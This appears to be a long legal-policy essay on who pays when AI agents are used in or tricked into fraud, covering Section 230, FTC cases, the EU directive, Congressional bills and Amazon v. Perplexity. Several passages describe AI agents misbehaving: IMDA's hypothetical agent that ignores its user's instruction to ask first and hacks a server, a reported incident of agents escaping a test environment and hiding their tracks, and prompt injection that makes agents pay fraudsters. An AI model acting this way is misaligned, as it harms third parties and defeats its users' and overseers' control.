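Google did not grant all the requests in these figures, and a badly written request can still concern a real infringement. But the researchers' interviews with online services suggested that some removed material despite their doubts, because a mistaken removal was safer for them than a lawsuit. Section 512 lets a user contest a removal, and the host then restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. The services told the researchers that users rarely contested removals. Users may be deterred by having to give their name and address and accept the risk of a federal lawsuit.

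Some fraud reports would be wrong too. A copyright owner can at least point to the original work, but a person who reports fraud may have misunderstood a deal or want to hurt a competitor. Closing an account also does more damage than removing one link. If an agent provider had to close the bookkeeping app's account whenever someone reported a false debt demand, one report could shut out thousands of honest users.

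FOSTA, a 2018 exception to Section 230, shows how quickly companies may withdraw a whole service. It allowed more lawsuits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and created a federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Two days after the Senate passed it, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its personals section, including the parts for finding friends or dates. Craigslist said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services.

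FOSTA's benefits are harder to find. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the new crime only once. They already had other laws, and websites that had moved abroad were harder to investigate. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online. About 72 percent reported more economic instability since the law, and 34 percent reported more violence from clients. The survey can't isolate FOSTA's effects, because the respondents were volunteers and the FBI had seized Backpage, a major site for sex ads, only days before the law took effect.

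A fraud exception to Section 230 could have similar effects if it used words as broad as "facilitate". The dating-app case might then lead AI companies to refuse all romantic roleplay, which many adults use without deceiving anyone. A duty to close a particular account after evidence of a particular fraud would give companies much less reason to refuse such roleplay.

### Fraud that pays the platform

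The opposite risk is that a protected company keeps fraudulent business because it is profitable. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to internal documents described in Reuters articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta calls the estimate rough and too inclusive and says the true figure was lower, but would not provide it. The documents put annual revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion.

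Meta often suspected the advertisers of fraud. Its systems estimated the chance that each was committing fraud and banned those that scored at least 95 percent. It charged likely fraudsters below that level more for their ads. If the scores are accurate, 95 of every 100 advertisers at the threshold are fraudulent and five are honest. Not banning advertisers just below it makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser does about as much harm as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in business. That may be roughly true for Meta, which loses revenue when it bans an honest customer and does not repay fraud victims, but it is very unlikely to be true for society. Meta says it raised prices to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

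According to other documents, in early 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, about $135 million over six months. Meta says this was a projection and not a hard limit. The company expected total penalties of up to $1 billion, less than a third of the $3.5 billion it earned over a similar period from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk.

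Reports from users did little to change this. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. In one later case, a hacker took over a Canadian air force recruiter's account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month after the takeover the account was still up, and a former colleague who trusted it had lost C$40,000. A duty to act on notice would have been enough to stop this fraud without anyone monitoring private messages.

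Section 230 can't explain all of this, because Meta behaved much the same in countries where the law does not apply. But the documents suggest the company responds to large and certain penalties. Taiwan required platforms to verify every advertiser and, according to Meta's staff, threatened fines of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that disobeying would cost more than Meta's total profits there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government says investment scam ads then fell by 96 percent. The government had also built its own system for scanning ads and a website for reporting them, so the fall was not due to verification alone. In Meta's own tests in places with verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29 percent.

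When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in other countries. This recovered much of the lost revenue but, according to one document, also moved the harm to those countries. Verifying advertisers everywhere would prevent that. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue from blocking advertisers who remained unverified. Some of those advertisers would presumably be honest businesses that hadn't completed the verification process.

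Resellers were a weak point for Meta, as they were for Anthropic. Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 agencies, which share accounts with smaller agencies that Meta knows less about. Horwitz got access to such accounts for $30 or less each, after telling the sellers that he meant to break the rules. Meta left the large agencies' ads up until a human reviewed them, which sometimes never happened. Meta had adopted that delay to protect good customers from mistakes, but scammers also benefited from it by paying for access to the agencies' accounts.

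An agent provider has less to gain from tolerating fraud than Meta does. In Squire's experiment, each advance payment cost about 2.5 cents in model fees, so a thousand successful $70 scams would bring the AI companies only about $25. Meta auctions access to victims and can take a large share of what a scammer expects to earn. A much smaller penalty should therefore be enough to make an agent provider close an account that it knows is fraudulent. The same penalty could also make it close doubtful accounts, since an honest customer who pays $20 a month does not justify much legal risk.

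## Holding the maker of a tool liable: the Rytr order and the bills in Congress

If Section 230 does not bar a fraud victim's claim, she must still show that the agent provider broke a law or owed her a duty. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, an AI company, of breaking the law by selling a tool that could write false reviews. Rytr accepted an order, which the FTC cancelled a year later. Victims who sue for themselves face older obstacles. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would remove some of these obstacles, but only one clearly covers ordinary fraud.

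### The dog shampoo review

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with more than 40 templates for emails, blog posts and other text, including one called "Testimonial & Review". A subscriber could choose a tone, type a few words about a product and generate unlimited reviews. In an example from the FTC's complaint, a prompt that mentioned little more than dog shampoo produced a delighted owner's review, for which the model made up the claims that the dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

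In September 2024, the FTC claimed that Rytr had given subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and that its review template was unfair because it was likely to cause substantial harm and had almost no legitimate use. According to the complaint, some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews and a few had generated tens of thousands. Nobody could honestly review that many purchases, so those accounts at least deserved a closer look. But the FTC did not identify any review that a subscriber had posted or any shopper who had believed one.

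Rytr settled without paying anything. It agreed not to sell any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, but it could keep selling its general writing assistant. Anyone could still ask that assistant, or ChatGPT, for a review. The order would therefore have prevented few fake reviews, though it would have inconvenienced honest users very little.

### Supplying the means to deceive

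The FTC's first claim relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities". Under this theory, a company that supplies others with something to deceive consumers can violate the FTC Act even if it never deals with those consumers. The Supreme Court accepted the idea in 1922 in a case about Winsted Hosiery, a manufacturer that labeled underwear "Merino" or "Natural Wool" when some of it was only a tenth wool. The labels misled shoppers, though not the shopkeepers who sold them the underwear.

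Unlike Winsted's labels, which were false when they left the factory, a Rytr review deceived people only if somebody posted it uncorrected. Two of the FTC's five commissioners dissented largely for that reason. Melissa Holyoak pointed out that an honest customer could use the template for a first draft, and objected that the majority had assumed harm without evidence. Andrew Ferguson argued that the seller of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that customers would deceive people with the tool. He warned that otherwise the FTC could treat almost any generative AI tool as illegal because somebody might use it for fraud.

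The dissenters were right that the FTC needed better evidence of harm. But the lawful uses of a review tool don't justify letting it invent a purchase. Rytr could have asked users what they liked about the product and told the model to add no facts of its own. Answering would have taken an honest reviewer perhaps a minute.

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December the FTC set the Rytr order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not alleged a violation and that the order burdened innovation without good reason.

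The theory survived, at least in Ferguson's narrower version. That version would easily cover the developer of the Telegram bot that helped scammers write to romance victims, since the developer advertised to fraudsters. It would cover the provider of the underlying model only once the provider had reason to know what the bot was for. In February 2024, the FTC had proposed a similar standard for impersonation scams, which would make it illegal for a company to supply goods or services that it knew or had reason to know would be used for impersonation. The FTC mentioned AI platforms as an example.

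### Checks drawn on other people's accounts

The older Qchex case is a closer match for AI agents. Users of the Qchex website typed in a name and a bank account number, and the site created a check and sent it to whomever they chose. Fraudsters typed in other people's account numbers. Over about six years, Neovi, the company behind the site, froze more than 13,000 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had issued about 155,000 checks worth more than $400 million.

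Neovi argued that it only supplied software and that its users had caused the harm. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2010 because Neovi's Qchex service had itself created and delivered the checks without properly verifying that users controlled the accounts. The court upheld an order requiring Neovi to give up about $535,000 in revenue.

The FTC won on unfairness, the second of the two theories it later used against Rytr. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company knew about any particular fraud, but it must consider how a precaution would burden honest users, which a strictly liable provider has no reason to do.

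An agent that writes and sends a false debt demand does much the same for its user as Qchex did. Neovi could have verified that a user controlled a bank account, but an agent provider often can't verify that a debt exists. The FTC would have a stronger case against a provider that let new customers contact thousands of strangers without verifying anything.

Only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so victims can't sue under it, and enforcement may change with a change of commissioners. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also stopped the FTC from using its quickest court procedure to recover victims' money, unless the company broke a more specific rule.

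### The telemarketing rule and deliberate ignorance

One such rule, the Telemarketing Sales Rule, forbids anyone to give substantial assistance to a telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule's main provisions, such as the ban on lying about what is for sale. The FTC can seek refunds for victims and penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A victim can also sue, but only after losing more than $50,000.

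The FTC used this rule against Universal Processing Services, a payment processor. Telemarketers had charged people for a promise to lower their credit card interest rates, and the processor had opened the merchant accounts that collected the money. A judge found that the processor had substantially assisted the fraud and ordered it, jointly with the fraudsters, to repay the victims' full loss of about $1.7 million. An appeals court upheld the order in 2017. The processor had earned only fees on the sales, but it owed the whole amount if the fraudsters could not pay.

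A company that sold voice agents to a fraudulent call center and ignored clear warnings could be liable in the same way. The rule covers only telephone sales campaigns, so it would not apply to the dating apps or a false invoice sent by email.

Conscious avoidance also requires more than carelessness. Telnyx's failure to notice that a customer's address was a hotel would probably not qualify, but switching off fraud alerts for a profitable customer might. The standard partly corrects the weakness of rules that depend on knowledge, because a provider can't protect itself by refusing to follow up a suspicion, but a provider that never looks for fraud may never become suspicious.

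### Why victims' own lawsuits are hard

A victim who sues an agent provider for negligence first has to overcome the fraudster's part in the harm, because American courts often hold that someone else's crime breaks the legal link between a careless act and the harm. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. A hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken, for example, can be liable for a burglary. The exception fits fraud on an agent fairly well, since the main reason to guard against planted instructions is that criminals plant them. It helps less when a fraudster uses a general-purpose model to deceive someone and the provider had no particular warning about that user. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI listed this as its first problem with existing law, which it expected to do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

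Fraud victims also usually lose only money, and courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss more than claims for injury or property damage. The classic explanation comes from *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender relied on a careless audit of a company that turned out to be insolvent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that liability for negligence would expose accountants to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. Holding a provider liable for an agent that writes to strangers raises the same concern on a larger scale.

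Some courts have applied similar reasoning to identity theft. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), an impostor had obtained credit cards in the plaintiff's name. South Carolina's highest court held that the banks owed the plaintiff no duty because he was not their customer. A federal judge in Tennessee reached the opposite result in 2007, reasoning that a bank should take reasonable steps to verify an applicant's identity because the harm to the person being impersonated was easy to foresee.

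The possible victims may also be a limited and identifiable group. In 2013, an appeals court applying New Jersey law let card issuers pursue a negligence claim against the processor Heartland after hackers stole card data from it. Heartland knew which banks would suffer if it failed to protect the data. An agent provider could argue that it doesn't know in advance whom its customers will contact. A victim might answer that the provider's servers hold the messages sent to each person, and that the 25,000 people on the dating apps were a large but countable group.

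A claim that the provider deliberately helped a fraud is not subject to the limits on recovering financial losses, but it generally requires proof of actual knowledge. In *Taamneh* and *Cox*, the Supreme Court was reluctant to infer guilt merely because a company had served wrongdoers.

A user's contract with her agent's provider can leave her worse off if the agent is defrauded. Software companies commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over the past year. If she pays $20 a month and her agent sends $8,000 to a swindler, such a clause would limit her recovery to $240. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability, complains that AI developers use contracts with other businesses to push responsibility onto smaller companies. Its main concern is catastrophic harm, but the same clauses apply when an agent pays a false invoice.

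### The EU directive leaves out lost money

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A manufacturer also remains liable when an outsider exploits a weakness in its product, so a criminal's involvement does not necessarily defeat the claim.

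The directive does not cover fraud victims' losses, though these provisions would help them considerably if it did. It covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its preamble states that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. The directive also protects only people, not companies, and excludes property and data used only for professional purposes.

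| What happens | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Planted text makes a consumer's agent pay €5,000 to a fraudster | No |
| Planted text makes the agent delete her family photographs | Yes, if a defect in the agent allowed it |
| A romance scam costs her €5,000 and causes a diagnosed depression | Perhaps the treatment, but not the €5,000 |
| The agent of a small company pays a false invoice | No |

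In the third case, she would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused her depression. The directive still would not cover the €5,000, because it covers only losses that result from the injury, and here the financial loss led to the illness.

National laws on contract and negligence still apply, and some allow more recovery for financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove under those laws, but withdrew it in 2025.

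### Alice's agent breaks into a server

IMDA's discussion paper tests both negligence and strict liability on an imaginary case that ends in fraud. Alice uses a computer-operating agent from Company Y as a personal assistant. She keeps her details in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z, and tells the agent to ask her before any high-impact action. One night the agent has to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight, but Z's service is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into Z's servers. This disrupts Z's business and exposes other people's documents, and criminals use the leaked data to steal some of those people's identities.

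Company Y had told users that the agent might take unexpected actions and that they were responsible for whatever it did. Alice did more than most people would, and the agent still ignored her. The group was uneasy about disclaimers like Company Y's because, if every company in the chain used one, the risk would end up with consumers, who often can't judge it.

Under negligence, the members disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen the loss. Committing a computer crime to book a class seems a drastic escalation for a personal assistant. But courts generally require only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. In the paper's example, a trading agent steals other people's money. Its owner could not have predicted the theft but should have known that the agent might cause financial losses.

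That distinction would help victims of prompt injection. Providers know that criminals try to make agents send them money, so a provider could not escape liability just because it had never seen the particular trick. It could still avoid liability if its precautions were reasonable. In Alice's case, the group thought every company might have taken reasonable care, in which case the identity-theft victims would get no compensation under negligence law.

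Strict liability would compensate them, but the losses covered could be of any size. IMDA's group considered limiting it to high-risk uses or to products sold to consumers, capping the amount, or counting the steps between the agent and the victim. Z is one step from the agent, and the people whose identities criminals stole are perhaps two. A cap would limit liability for fraud better than counting steps, because an agent can send lying messages to thousands of people, and each of them is only one step away.

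The group also discussed legal presumptions that would require the company to disprove fault. These seem especially well suited to agents, because the company usually holds the logs and the victim doesn't. But most members thought existing contract and negligence law could handle many cases.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering several ways to make these claims easier. According to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), a separate bill, the AI AGENT Act, is mainly about agents' access to online platforms.

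| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Dick Durbin (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Status | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Introduced in the Senate by October 1, 2026 | House discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
| Who could sue | Individuals, groups of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general; probably some hacking victims | People harmed by an AI agent, including third parties |
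| For what harm | Physical, emotional, financial or reputational injury, or damage to property | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm caused by AI agents |
| Standard for developers | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defective product | No reasonable safeguards, although the developer knew or should have known the agent could hack | Liability even with reasonable care |
| Ordinary fraud | Covered, if the victim proves the developer's fault or a defect caused the loss | Not covered without hacking | Depends on how the final text defines harm and misconduct |

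#### The AI LEAD Act: AI as a product

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which would remove the main obstacle that fraud victims face under the European directive. A claimant could argue that the developer designed the system carelessly or failed to give adequate warnings, that the system did not perform as expressly promised, or that it was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The last ground would apply even if the developer took all possible care and had no contract with the victim. It would also cover foreseeable misuse, and fraud is foreseeable.

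A victim bringing a design claim would normally have to show that the developer could have reduced the risk with a reasonable alternative design. That would be fairly easy if her agent paid a false invoice because it never asked her to confirm new bank details. A confirmation step is inexpensive to build, and users would see it only when a supplier's details changed.

A romance-scam victim would have a harder case. She could point to Grok 4.7's refusals in Squire's marketplace experiment as evidence that developers can train models to refuse. The developer could reply that such a model would also refuse honest sellers and people who enjoy romantic roleplay. The court would have to weigh the loss of those legitimate uses against the fraud the design prevents.

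That comparison looks much like negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that American law on design defects has also moved toward negligence since 1998, when an influential guide for judges adopted a test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. The bill's strict liability may therefore be less strict in practice than it sounds. But the bill lets a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the incident is the kind that defects ordinarily cause, which would help a victim who can't inspect the model.

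The victim would also still have to prove that the developer's fault or the defect was a "proximate cause" of her loss, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. The bill has no special rule for crimes by third parties, so developers could continue to blame the fraudster. It also doesn't mention Section 230, so a provider could still try to claim that protection.

The bill would hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. The dating-app victims would then have a claim against the studio, but they would have to find the studio first. A deployer could also be liable in the developer's place if a victim can't reach the developer because it is bankrupt or abroad. The bill does not automatically make a developer liable for a missing deployer, though that rule would be more useful against fraud through an agent, because the deployer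 is often the party that disappears.

The bill's definition of "claimant" includes companies, but its clause on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. A small business whose agent paid a false invoice might therefore suffer a harm that the bill covers and still be unable to sue. Congress could fix this with a small change to the wording.

The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waived a victim's rights or unreasonably limited liability, which would probably include the $240 cap in the earlier example. Developers would respond partly by raising prices, which would spread the cost across honest users. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes the broader objection that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

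Some courts already treat AI systems as products without a new law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot's alleged role in a death. Product law has always covered that kind of harm, but it does much less for people who have lost only money.

#### The Hawley-Murphy bill: agents that hack

The AI Agent Accountability Act responds to a different problem, hacking by AI agents themselves. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked other organizations' systems, including government websites. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes one incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data and cover their tracks. The main American hacking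 law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends largely on what a person intended, and nobody may have intended such an attack.

The bill would amend that law. As 葉 describes it, operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. Since many leading models can hack, most disputes would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) also describes criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents.

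The existing law lets some victims sue, so they could probably sue under the new provisions too. But such a suit is a poor way to recover stolen savings, because in 2021 the Supreme Court read the law's definition of loss as focusing on technological harm, such as the cost of repairing damaged files.

If an agent used a stolen password to empty a bank account, the bill might apply, because the agent would have entered the account without permission. It would not apply to a romance scam, in which the victim sends the money herself. It would also do little about prompt injection, in which an outsider attacks the agent, because it is aimed at agents that attack others. Senator Ashley Moody raised AI-powered fraud at the Senate hearing on rogue agents, but this bill addresses a different problem.

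#### The CLAIM Act: liability despite reasonable care

Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (news release, Targeted News Service), would set a stricter standard of liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

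A stranger could then sue without first showing that she had a relationship with the developer or that one of its safeguards was inadequate. Whether this would help most fraud victims depends on what counts as misconduct by an agent. As with Section 230, the law may treat a lie the model invents differently from one it only translates.

Congress would need to settle that question before applying strict liability to fraud. A developer that paid for every lie its model translated would have good reason to restrict translation, and much of the harm would fall on honest users. Liability for facts that a model invents to obtain money would be narrower, and developers could reduce it through training. This narrower liability would only partly cover the dating apps, because the studio itself supplied the central deception.

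### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation. The companies that met President Trump that month signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding", according to Roll Call, but fraud victims can't sue over them if they are not also legally binding.

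One good argument for this approach is that a court looks at what happened and doesn't need to predict every misuse in advance. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both apply to AI agents. But he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, and warned that having to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws and other laws written for human offenders. The Rytr case shows another limit, because the administration wants AI companies to be liable, but the FTC chairman it appointed led the agency in giving up its order against Rytr.

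Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he argues that liability law may be the best tool for governing AI, since what a company pays can rise with the dangers it creates.

The law places duties on people and companies, not on AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling an AI to follow the law to telling a cow to do so. If an AI agent harms someone, but no person intended the harm and every company took reasonable care, the victim may have nobody to sue.

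Most fraud through agents does not fall into this gap, because a human fraudster intended it, even if the victim can't find him. Weil's objection applies more directly to an honest user whose agent lies without being told to. Suppose she asks an agent to sell her car, and it falsely tells a buyer that the brakes are new. She didn't know about the lie, so she probably hasn't committed fraud. The buyer may be able to cancel the sale, since she shouldn't profit from a false statement made for her. If she has already spent the money, the buyer will want to recover it from the provider, but a negligence claim for a purely financial loss may fail.

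## Registering and identifying agents: Amazon v. Perplexity and the AI AGENT Act

Anyone who wants to sue over an agent's lie must first find out whose agent it was. That can be difficult because an agent working through its user's account often looks like the user. Amazon has been in court with Perplexity since November 2025 over a shopping agent that did not identify itself. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill, would give users a right to bring agents onto the largest platforms if the agents' providers register with the FTC. Registration would make some agents easier to trace, but the bill doesn't settle who pays when a fraudster tricks an agent.

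### Shopping on Amazon through Comet

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. A user who has logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to shop for her. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to proceed.

A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), that choice was at the core of the dispute because the string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store.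 Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity evaded it with an update within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, arguing that the store had to consent as well as the customer. Perplexity replied that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

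Amazon sells its own agents, but a store also has ordinary reasons to want to know when software is shopping, such as telling an agent from a thief. However, Amazon wanted this information partly to block Perplexity's agent. If identifying an agent gets it blocked, even an honest provider has a reason to hide it.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect and cancelled it on August 4.

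The hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. The judges reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, because the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity. They found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak because only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

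On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, but that ruling decided only the temporary order, and the lawsuit continues. The judges had noted that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms of service. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

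Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that these details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

Perplexity successfully argued in court that the Assistant has no intent "apart from what the user directs it to do". American banks take much the same view when they treat an agent's transfers as the customer's own. If a court applied that reasoning to payments, a Perplexity user whose agent paid a swindler might bear the loss. The Ninth Circuit took care to avoid this result by limiting its decision to the meaning of "access" and leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

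### A right to use an agent

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give agents that identify themselves a right of access. Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the bill is pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, and its summary of the introduced version describes the same main parts as the draft.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft from Senator Warner's office, covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. Their users could appoint an agent to shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.

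In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used the interface. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an independent certification body would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. Certification would create a presumption that the provider meets its duties, but evidence could overturn it. Biometric Update's *US senators draft legislation targets privacy safety of AI agents* notes that certification is not an absolute safe harbor.

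The agent would have to show the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm or depart from her directions. It could use her data only for the task and could not pass its authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) also recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy agents for consumers, because no rule currently requires them to disclose conflicts of interest.

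A provider couldn't remove these duties through its terms of service, so a disclaimer like the one in IMDA's example, which made users responsible for whatever the agent did, wouldn't excuse a careless provider.

The FTC could deregister a provider that broke the duties, and a pattern of violations by its agents would count against it. A platform could cut off an agent if its provider had not registered, the user had withdrawn consent, or the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". Violations would also count as violations of an FTC rule, which could help the agency recover victims' money.

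These duties protect the agent's user much better than they protect strangers. An agent that writes to romance-scam victims exactly as its user directs is loyal to that user. The draft's record-keeping duty has the same weakness. The agent must keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, except for records the user has told it to delete, so a fraudster could presumably order it to delete the evidence. Providers should keep records that might show fraud for a fixed period, even if the user asks for them to be deleted.

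### What an agent credential could contain

The draft leaves the technical design to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would identify or develop standards for revocable credentials that limit what an agent may do. Platforms would also need a way to verify an agent's identity and registration. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) uses the phrase "Know Your Agent", modeled on "know your customer", for part of the same problem in financial markets. An agent's counterparty needs to know who authorized the agent and within what limits, and someone must be able to reconstruct what happened.

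Suppose a woman wants an agent to buy household goods from a large online store. A credential could work like this:

1. The FTC registers the agent's provider and publishes a public key that anyone can use to check the provider's digital signatures.
2. The provider gives her agent its own private key. It signs a statement that links the agent to the provider and to a reference number for her file.
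3. She logs in to the store herself and approves some limits, such as $100 per order, her saved address only, for 30 days. The store issues a credential that contains these limits and works only with her agent's key.
4. The agent signs each order. The store checks the signature, the provider's registration and the limits, and makes sure that nobody has revoked the credential.
5. The store and the provider both record the order.

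| What the credential connects | Who vouches for it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| This particular agent | Provider | Provider, for example after a hack |
| The provider | FTC or a certification body | FTC |
| The person responsible for the agent | Provider, which keeps the file | Provider, if her identity proves false |
| What the agent may do | User | User |

Neither the agent nor its provider would need the woman's password. A thief who stole the agent's key could spend only within her limits, as with the card networks' tokens. The store wouldn't need to see her file, because the provider could match the reference number to a name when it received a valid request.

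Revocation involves a trade-off between security and reliability. If the store checks for revoked credentials once a day, a thief may have almost a day to use a stolen one. If credentials expire every ten minutes unless the provider renews them, the thief has at most ten minutes, but an outage at the provider also stops every honest agent. Short expiry makes sense for large payments and is probably unnecessary for looking up a parcel.

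The credential also has to cover every company in the supply chain. If the bookkeeping app offers the agent, the app's owner is the provider under the draft's definition, and the company whose model runs the agent may not need to register. A store could then trace a false invoice to the app and its user, but might not learn which AI company could stop the same person from using another app.

### When the agent is deceived or exceeds its authority

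Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not allocate losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authority. It also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. In the firm's example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it books a much more expensive room than the user expected. The hotel and the guest could still dispute the bill even though the agent was genuine and its provider had registered.

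A credential would make some of these disputes easier to resolve. If the woman set a limit of $100 and the store accepted an order for $300, the store could have refused it and should bear the loss. If a hacker took the agent's key from the provider, the provider was in the best position to prevent the theft. But if planted text leads the agent to pay $90 to a fake seller on the store's marketplace, the record would be evidence against her, as with a signed payment mandate.

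The duty to avoid foreseeable harm might help her in that case, since the FTC could act against the provider. But the draft doesn't require the provider to repay her, and the agency is unlikely to open a case over $90. She would still have to dispute the charge with her card issuer or rely on her contract with the provider.

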